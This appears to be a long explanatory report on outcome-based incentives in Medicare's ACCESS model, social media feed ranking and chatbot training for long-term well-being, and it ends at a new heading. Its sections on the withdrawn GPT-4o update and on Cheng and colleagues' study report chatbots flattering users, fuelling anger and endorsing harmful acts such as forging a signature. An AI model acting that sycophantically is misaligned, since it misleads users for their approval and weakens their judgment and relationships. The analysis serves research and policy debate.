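*Assessing ACCESS*, by the health policy consultancy McDermott+, points out that the payments don't adjust for how ill patients are. CMS answers that the targets depend on where each patient starts. A patient with a systolic pressure of 160 succeeds by reaching 145, so organisations have less reason to avoid patients who are far from 130.

This helps with severity but not with the number of conditions. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of meeting any one target, independently of the others. Someone with only high blood pressure has two targets (blood pressure and weight) and a 64% chance of meeting both. Someone who also has high cholesterol and prediabetes has four targets and a 41% chance of meeting them all. If 80% of an organisation's patients have all three conditions and the rest have only high blood pressure, about 46% of its patients will succeed and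 it will earn 91% of the full payment. A competitor that provides the same quality of care, but where only 40% of patients have all three conditions, will reach 55% and earn the full payment.

Earlier schemes suggest that some providers respond to incentives like these. In 2003 Yujing Shen studied addiction treatment in Maine, which had begun to tie providers' funding to their results. After the change, the share of the most severe drug and alcohol users fell among clients covered by the scheme, with no similar fall among comparable clients funded by Medicaid. Britain began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets in 2004 and let them exclude unsuitable patients from the calculation. Tim Doran and colleagues found that the typical practice excluded about 6% of patients in the first year, while about 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. Most doctors don't seem to have abused the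 rule, although practices that excluded more patients reported somewhat better results.

Payment by results can disappoint for reasons other than selection. In *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, Barr (2026) says such programmes have had mixed results in significant part because many organisations lack the operational and measurement systems to meet the requirements.

### Comparing the defences

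**Measures outside the operator's control** are probably the best protection against false records. ACCESS requires blood pressure cuffs that transmit readings automatically, bans manual entry, and uses an average of at least three readings. But patients may report their own weight, and success in treating pain, depression or anxiety is measured by questionnaires. CMS forbids changes to the wording or order of the questions, though a coach that talks to a patient every day could still influence the answers.

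Organisations can also choose when to submit the final blood pressure result, from 90 days before the year ends to 60 days after. Suppose a patient's true average is 133, and the three-reading average varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of getting below 130 is 27% on a single day, but 85% at least once in six separate days. CMS monitors for suspicious patterns and can demand device logs. Choosing the measurement date at random would remove most of this advantage. CMS's original rules required a final result at the end of the year to show that improvements had lasted, but under the newer guidance, a patient who meets the targets early still counts as a success even if they later get worse.

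**Risk adjustment** compares each organisation's results with those expected for patients like its own. CMS will adjust its published results this way, so accepting difficult patients should do less damage to an organisation's reputation. But adjustment can only account for recorded differences between patients, and it gives organisations a reason to record as many illnesses as possible.

**Counting dropouts as failures** stops an organisation from improving its results by losing the patients who do badly. If 1,000 people enrol, 700 finish and 400 succeed, the success rate is 57% among those who finish but 40% among those who enrolled. ACCESS counts everyone who enrolled except people who move away or become ineligible, and it restricts organisations' ability to remove patients. But counting dropouts gives organisations more reason to turn away people who seem likely to drop out, such as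 those without a stable home.

**Random audits** deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If auditors checked one patient in 20 and only took back the money for false successes, cheating would still be profitable. To make a false success worth $576 unprofitable, they would need to add a fine of about $11,000. CMS can audit organisations at random, recover payments and expel participants, and the threat of expulsion may be a stronger deterrent than the repayments.

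CMS will also randomly assign about 10% of applicants to a control group in the first year. This can show whether the programme helps the people an organisation signs up, but not whom the organisation avoided signing up. To find that out, CMS would have to compare the people who enrol with all the eligible patients in the area.

Limits on how an AI system may influence people matter most when its score depends on what they say or want. A developer could keep an AI coach's learning algorithm from seeing questionnaire answers, have an independent person ask the questions, and let only the user change a goal. Each limit also prevents some useful help. A coach for depression has to change how people think about their lives, so a rule that prevented all such influence would also prevent the treatment.

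## Changing what a social media feed is ranked for

Social media companies have the same problem as the walking app, on a much larger scale. They may want users to keep coming back, or to feel that their time was well spent, but they find out too late to use those results when ranking individual posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, this is why nearly every platform ranks posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning anything a user does in response to a post, such as liking it, replying to it or watching to the end.

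For each candidate post, machine-learning models estimate the probability $p_i$ that this particular user will take each possible action. The system multiplies each probability by a weight $w_i$ that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by their totals:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

X, formerly Twitter, published the weights it uses to rank posts on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, counts about 60 predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. The weight on reports is so large partly because reports are rare, and a smaller weight would hardly affect the total.

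Suppose a user follows a museum, which has posted a painting, and a columnist, who has posted an attack on a politician. The probabilities here are invented:

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| Attack | 5% | 4% | 0.02% | 0.178 | 0.098 |

With X's weight for replies, the attack ranks first. Cutting that weight to 3 puts the painting first, although the user would react to both posts the same way. X also raises the reply weight to 20 for original posts by people who follow the user back, so if a friend had posted the painting, it would have scored 0.30 and ranked well above the attack.

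Companies often adjust these numbers. In 2023, Twitter's formula made a reply worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that the company had revised the file soon after releasing it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made the best-known attempt to change a feed's weights to improve users' well-being. In late 2017 the company published a review of academic research, which suggested that talking to people you care about on social media can be good for you, while passively scrolling through their posts may make you feel worse. Mark Zuckerberg then changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the feed would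 favour posts that people would want to discuss with their friends.

Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook tried to rank its feed for meaningful content. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, and designed its systems to match their answers. But a panel can't rate every post for every user. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the feed in practice optimised a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

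Each step made the target easier to count and moved it further from well-being. Much of the research compared people who used social media in different ways, so it couldn't show that getting someone to comment more would make them happier. The formula also counted a furious comment the same as a kind one.

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. They showed that the 2018 formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Facebook's own researchers warned of unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and found that misinformation and toxic posts were especially common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company they were posting more attacks because attacks now spread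 further.

Facebook staff proposed removing the credit for predicted chains of reshares, which they thought would help users. The company did this for political and health information, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the proxy metric.

The *Washington Post* reported a month later that Facebook had gradually reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction and set it to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active.

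Facebook answered that the 2018 change was meant to encourage conversations between friends and family, that people will exploit any ranking system, and that it had a team working to limit this. It also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that one formula divided a country, but it doesn't address whether the formula made anyone's life better, and Partnership on AI found no public evaluation of that. Facebook was evidently willing to give up some use, at least for a while, since it told investors that a related set of changes, to video, had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

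### Engagement against what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with users' opinions of individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

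The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (by 0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

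Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's timeline. But most of the drop in partisan content came from removing the other side's tweets, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Its effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. People may have been asking for a more comfortable feed, which isn't necessarily less divisive. Favoring the less hostile tweet when two were equally wanted reduced hostility without adding more posts from the reader's own side.

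The pool held only 20 tweets, and the algorithm had selected about half of them. With a larger pool, people might have picked more civil posts by their opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They rated tweets on only one occasion, so the study can't show how months of a different feed would affect people.

Longer experiments have given mixed results. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly selected Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their feelings towards opponents didn't change detectably.

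In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed. Switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative. The reverse switch had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between parties. Turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects it has already had, which makes the earlier null result harder to interpret.

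In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing fewer posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more of them made people cooler by a similar amount. The effect was small. The researchers also chose which posts to demote, so the experiment isn't evidence that ranking by users' own stated wishes would do the same.

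The most direct test of stated wishes took place outside any real platform. In 2023 Poruz Khambatta and colleagues built recommendation systems that predicted either what a person would choose or what they ideally wanted to choose, and randomly assigned 6,488 people to one or the other. The system based on ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users were more likely to say that their time had been well spent, that they would pay for the service and that they would use it again. They answered after a short session, though, and people often don't pay for things they say they would.

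### Training a feed on survey answers

Asking users "Do you want to see more posts like this?" gives them a moment to think, so their answers should reflect considered choices better than clicks do. A platform can train a model on the answers it receives, predict how other users would answer, and add the prediction to the formula as another term. In the earlier example, suppose the predicted answer ranges from −1 for no to 1 for yes, and is 0.3 for the painting and −0.1 for the attack. With a weight of 0.2, the painting's score rises to 0.21 and the attack's falls to 0.158, so the painting now ranks above the attack even though the weight on replies hasn't changed.

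YouTube used to rank videos by clicks, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails, and then switched to watch time. For years now, it has used viewer ratings in its ranking. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five, and uses a model to predict the ratings of people it didn't ask. YouTube hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge whether this has made viewers better off.

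Survey responses are scarce. A popular post may collect thousands of likes and no survey responses, so the model has to predict them from responses to similar posts. Its predictions will be least accurate for unusual posts and new users. The predicted responses are also still a proxy, which a platform can overoptimise.

People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. JOPR reports that when X includes a survey in the feed, it appears in the twelfth position, so someone who stops scrolling after ten posts never sees it. Suppose heavy users make up 20% of the audience but give 60% of the answers, and 70% of them want more political arguments, compared with 20% of everyone else. The survey would show 50% in favour when the true figure is 30%. Giving light users' answers more weight would correct this if the light users who answer are typical of those who don't.

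The change may also cost the company money, because platforms sell attention to advertisers and a feed that people find more worthwhile may hold less of it. The loss may be temporary, however. Partnership on AI cites John Doerr's account that YouTube's watch time fell after it demoted clickbait, then recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos.

In 2024 Tom Cunningham and colleagues from industry and universities reviewed what companies had learned about ranking by signals other than engagement. They concluded that ranking by engagement is effective at keeping users, but that adding surveys about individual posts and measures of quality can keep more of them. In *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a Tech Policy Press interview about the review, a former Facebook employee says many companies had made the same discoveries independently.

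This suggests that a company could adopt survey-trained ranking out of self-interest. But the review also found that ranking changes seldom affect broad attitudes such as well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A feed can therefore get better at showing people posts they approve of without any evidence that their lives have improved.

### The Meta settlement

Governments have recently tried to make companies change their feeds. On 26 August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit in which state attorneys general accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. About $5 billion of that depends on competitors accepting similar rules.

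The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main design changes for users under 18. Meta must limit them to two hours a day and block use between midnight and 6am, unless a parent lifts these restrictions. Notifications will be off by default overnight and during school hours. Meta must also hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that isn't personalised. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the deal, quotes further terms, including pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use and a setting that lets teenagers turn off autoplay.

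Most of these measures limit when and how long teenagers can use the apps, but the ranking formula can still maximise engagement within those limits. The time limit doesn't count videos of at least 22 minutes, so a system rewarded for longer use might learn to recommend more of them. Hiding like counts doesn't change what the formula rewards, though it could affect ranking indirectly if teenagers then give fewer likes and the models learn from that.

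Only the non-personalised feed replaces the ranking objective, and only for users who choose it. It shows posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that few users change default settings and that the option covers only the home feed. Citing the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), she also argues that chronological order is a poor alternative, and she would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people their feed favours. The Twitter audit partly supports her, since its participants liked the chronological tweets slightly less overall, though they liked the chronological political tweets more.

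The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) welcomes the new limits but objects that Meta will still earn nearly all its money by selling attention. The settlement could have required Meta to rank teenagers' default feeds partly by what they say is worth their time, and to publish the effects of doing so. It gives an independent auditor access to Meta's internal data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

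## Training conversational assistants for long-term benefit

People can rate a chatbot's answer within seconds of reading it, but it may take weeks to see whether the answer helped them. The developer usually never finds out, so most training relies on the quick ratings.

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

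$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be about one point higher than B's. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, so the chatbot learns whatever makes people prefer an answer at the moment they compare the two.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that preference training suits tasks where success is obvious at once, but pushes chatbots towards validation and easy agreement on questions where it isn't. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to summarise her lease. A rater can check the summary against the lease, and a summary that looks right to a careful reader probably is right. If Ruth asks whether she was right to skip her sister's birthday after an argument, the rater hears only her side and can't see whether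 the sisters are still speaking a month later.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more flattering to users. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

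OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. Its early assessment was that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't give the signals' weights, but as with a social media feed, a small change in weights can change which answer scores highest.

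OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These mostly measured approval, which the update had been trained to increase.

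In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

### Sycophancy and apologies

A flattering chatbot might be merely irritating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science*, looked for more serious effects. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do:

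- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which the paper's chart presents as a gap above the human rate, so it probably means about 87%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they have behaved badly, all chosen because the community had said yes, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

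The first and third figures count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave a clear verdict on fewer than a third of the advice questions and fewer than a quarter of the harmful statements, so these rates don't describe all its answers. On the Reddit posts, any disagreement with the community counts as sycophancy, though the researchers report that the finding also holds when they compare the models with other human judges.

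They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's ratings compared with the other replies, on a 1-to-7 scale.

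| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warmer tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again, so training a model on their ratings would make it more sycophantic.

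The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm than the live chat because they came with an outside verdict on who was wrong. In the live chat, some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The researchers also instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. With no neutral version, the difference in results could come from flattery, undeserved criticism or both. The "dependence" in the title refers to what participants said after one session about using the model again, and nobody checked whether they did.

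The models tested are also old. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025 preprint) ran the tests from March to August 2025, and the proprietary models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Later models may flatter less, but their advice could be worse in other ways. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Harsh Kumar and colleagues asked experts to compare AI advice with top-voted Reddit advice. The experts preferred the AI advice overall, and GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

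### Advice that people follow

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after a conversation, whereas Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed people for two to three weeks. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK, who each talked to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied the model's instructions between these groups, changing whether it was told to follow safe practice, give specific or general advice, and use the person's details. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

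At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. Even for the most serious problems, the figure was 62%. But following the advice didn't seem to make them better off. On a combined score from ten well-being questionnaires, the advice groups were 0.09 points below the hobby group straight after the conversation. By the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average advantage over chatting about hobbies.

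People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group, which suggests that people who are ready to change something tend both to take advice and to feel better. Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 points, which was only enough to bring those people level with the hobby group.

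Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have felt without one. Twenty minutes is also very little time to change someone's life, and a human adviser might have done no better. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, so the result provides little evidence about unfiltered chatbots or people in crisis.

Systems designed for well-being may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the Flourish app, found that the app helped students maintain or increase positive feelings such as calm. The benefit was mainly in positive emotions, so it is unclear how much the app helped with depression or anxiety.

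In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model every day for five days. The model had either no information about them, access to their earlier conversations, or a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a survey. How close people felt to the AI, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Asking an AI for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. But all three groups used an AI, so changes common to all of them might partly come from thinking about relationships for five days.

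### The well-being mode

None of these studies of general-purpose chatbots trained a model to produce long-term benefits. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers do this in at least one widely available mode, which users would have to switch on. The proposal comes from the leaders of a three-year, $3.6 million project funded by the Templeton Foundation, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*. It turns on three choices that developers currently make by default:

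| Choice | Usual training | Well-being mode | For Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to judge success (horizon) | At the end of the turn | Days or weeks later, by clarity, regret and progress towards goals | Whether she is glad in a month of how she handled the argument |
| Whose interests count | The current user's | The user's, with limits on harm to others and on unequal treatment of different groups | Her sister counts too |
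| What role the assistant plays | It complies unless a safety rule intervenes | The user picks a role, and can overrule any disagreement | She can ask for a challenge or just for help with a text message |

The proposed roles for the assistant are *concierge* (do what I ask), *collaborator* (think it through with me) and *coach* (challenge me). These roles are the most practical part of the proposal because a developer could offer them without first measuring how users' lives are going.

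Deciding when to measure the outcome is harder. Ruth might resent her apology a week later but be glad of it after a year, so measuring her regret at one month would arbitrarily favour some advice over other advice. Deciding whose interests to count is harder still. Ruth's sister never agreed to take part and will never fill in a questionnaire, so the system would have to protect her with rules about what Ruth's assistant may encourage.

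### Three training signals

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train for a longer horizon, at very different costs.

The easiest way to train an assistant for long-term benefit is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, which a developer could start doing immediately. If a user describes a disagreement with her sister, a reply could get credit for helping her tolerate uncertainty, inviting her to consider her sister's point of view, or comforting her without declaring her right. But these features are untested proxies, and Anderson and colleagues agree that researchers still need to check them against real outcomes. A chatbot could also earn credit superficially by learning to add "How might she see it?" to every reply.

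A *value model* takes more resources. It predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, so the chatbot can get feedback at every turn. To train one, the developer needs past conversations with known outcomes, such as how much people regretted their decisions two weeks later. Its predictions will be least reliable for kinds of conversation that were rare in that data, and the chatbot may drift towards those during training.

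The most expensive training signal comes from comparing whole conversations and favouring the ones that led to less regret or more clarity. The developer doesn't have to work out which reply made the difference, but every comparison requires two outcomes that take weeks to collect. The comparisons are also very noisy. Suppose one style of advice leaves people 0.05 standard deviations better off on average, which is about the benefit that Luettgau and colleagues found from using personal details. If a developer compares one person who got the better style with one who got the worse, the first will have the better outcome only 51.4% of the time. The developer would also have to assign the styles at random. Otherwise, training might reward a style because it was used with people whose problems were about to resolve anyway.

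### What reward shaping can do

A value model's predictions can supply a reward at every turn without changing which conversations score best overall. The technique is *potential-based reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the predicted outcome when the conversation is in state $s$. When it moves from $s$ to $s'$, the system gets an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

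where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, and $\Phi$ set to zero once the conversation is over, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, because every prediction in between is added once and subtracted once. That total depends only on how the conversation started.

Suppose that in a month Ruth will rate the clarity of her decision from 0 to 10, and the value model predicts a 4 when she starts typing. A candid conversation worries her at first but helps in the end, while a comforting one reassures her at first but leaves her worse off.

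| Conversation | Prediction at start, after turn 1 and after turn 2 | Actual rating | Reward for each turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 4, 3, 5 | 6 | −1, +2, +1 | +2 |
| Comforting | 4, 5, 3 | 2 | +1, −2, −1 | −2 |

Without shaping, the rewards would be 6 for the candid conversation and 2 for the comforting one, both arriving a month late. With shaping, the candid conversation still scores 4 higher, and the system gets some feedback at every turn. The difference would still be 4 even if the intermediate predictions were wrong, though bad predictions could slow learning. The system must still add up the rewards over the whole conversation, because it would choose comfort if it counted only the first turn's reward.

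Now suppose the developer replaces Ruth's later rating with her satisfaction rating when she closes the app, and she gives the comforting conversation a 7 and the candid one a 3. Shaping will spread those scores over the turns in the same way, and the system will learn to comfort her. Shaping preserves whatever ranking the final score implies, so it can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to specify the long-term objective first.

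### Objections to the proposal

Many people would find a chatbot that focuses on their long-term good intrusive or moralising, and might stop using it. Anderson and colleagues reply that the coaching mode is optional and that ordinary preference training can remain the default. This answers the objection for people who don't want the mode, but it also limits how much good the mode could do. People in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred replies that took their side, so those who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to choose the mode, or may switch it off the first time it disagrees with them.

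Developers could measure outcomes over weeks through brief, voluntary follow-ups that protect privacy, whereas at present they optimise engagement without auditing its effects. For evaluation, this answers fairly well the objection that such measurement is too noisy and too invasive. Detecting a benefit of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people in each group, which is a lot for a university but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. About 95% of the participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues came back for the follow-up, though they were members of a research panel. Outcomes this noisy are much less promising as a training signal, and Anderson and colleagues sensibly suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first.

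The reply is weaker on privacy. Elsewhere in the paper, the mode is meant to watch for repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, lost sleep and dependence on the assistant. That requires tracking very personal information, which is hard to reconcile with collecting as little as possible.

They answer the charge of imposing values, a form of paternalism, by relying on users being able to choose a role, see the reasons for any disagreement, and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. The bigger gap is that choosing a role doesn't determine what counts as success. If the provider decides to minimise regret, an assistant in the coach role might learn to recommend safe, unambitious choices, or to persuade people afterwards that they couldn't have done better. Letting users name the result they want, and measuring that, would be a stronger reply.

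The last objection is that better product design, such as role menus and instructions to the model, would be enough without new training. Anderson and colleagues answer that training a model for approval will keep undermining such additions. The evidence doesn't settle this. Cheng and colleagues made GPT-4o critical through instructions alone, and the Google DeepMind team used new instructions to stop its model from heightening the emotion in conversations. OpenAI also first responded to the sycophantic update by changing the model's instructions, although it then withdrew the update completely. But when Luettgau and colleagues told their model to follow safe practice or to give specific advice, neither instruction improved people's well-being. Instructions can clearly change what a chatbot says in a short conversation. Nobody has shown that either instructions or the proposed training make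 people better off, so it would be reasonable to try product design first, since it is cheaper.

### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected.

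OpenAI's updated Model Spec rejects approval as a target. It warns that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases where people most need its abilities (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). It also warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about their later opinion as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly treats benefit to humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own.

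Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to shape Claude's values, goes further towards making well-being an aim. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, and wants people to return to Claude only for the reasons they return to a friend who is good for them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules in OpenAI's document.

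Stating an aim doesn't mean training has achieved it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Both documents mostly describe behaviour, which a developer can check from transcripts. A transcript can show whether the model warned someone about an angry email, but not whether the warning saved a friendship or kept the person from making a complaint they needed to make.

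Both companies have published some data about users' lives. Anthropic's comes from its survey of Claude users. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly varied the topics and whether people typed or talked. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, but the researchers hadn't randomised the amount of use, so loneliness might have led to heavier use. Neither project compared one release with the next. Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update and to disclose what each mode is optimised for. A routine like that might have caught the GPT-4o problem before release, provided the tests measured something other than whether users liked the answers.

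## Testing whether people are better off

To find out whether a system has made people better off, its developers have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. If the system works by sending prompts, they also need to know whether the prompts have any effect.

### Two kinds of randomised trial

In an ordinary randomised trial of the walking app, researchers would randomly assign people to the app or a comparison group, then compare the groups' blood pressure after six months. This would show the app's overall effect on the outcome, but not whether a benefit came from the notifications, the step goals or the blood pressure cuff supplied with the app.

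A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each participant again at every decision point. Four times a day, the app in effect tosses a coin to decide whether Martin gets a notification. After six months it has tossed the coin about 700 times, and researchers can compare his walking after the notifications with his walking after the moments when none came. The effect of a notification is

$$\beta = E[Y_t \mid A_t = 1] - E[Y_t \mid A_t = 0],$$

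where $A_t$ is 1 if the app sends a notification at decision point $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $Y_t$ is the number of steps in the following hour. This simple difference is fair only if the chance of a notification is always the same. If a learning algorithm sends more of them in the evening, when Martin walks less anyway, notifications will look worse than they are. Researchers then have to give extra weight to decisions the algorithm was unlikely to make. They can do that only if it always leaves some chance of either decision, as Oralytics does.

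Each design can miss an effect that the other detects. Suppose a notification gets Martin to walk 300 steps at two o'clock, but he then skips his evening stroll. A micro-randomised trial that counts steps for an hour will show a gain of 300, but an ordinary trial will show that he walks no more than before. Or suppose he sets a goal in the app on the first day and walks more every day because of it, whether or not a notification has just arrived. The micro-randomised trial will show no gain, but the ordinary trial will show a clear gain.

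A system optimised for a health outcome needs tests of both the immediate effect of its prompts and their longer-term effect on health. The learning algorithm controls only the prompts, so if they have no effect, it has nothing useful to learn. But an algorithm can also become very good at producing an immediate effect that never leads to better health.

### myBPmyLife, link by link

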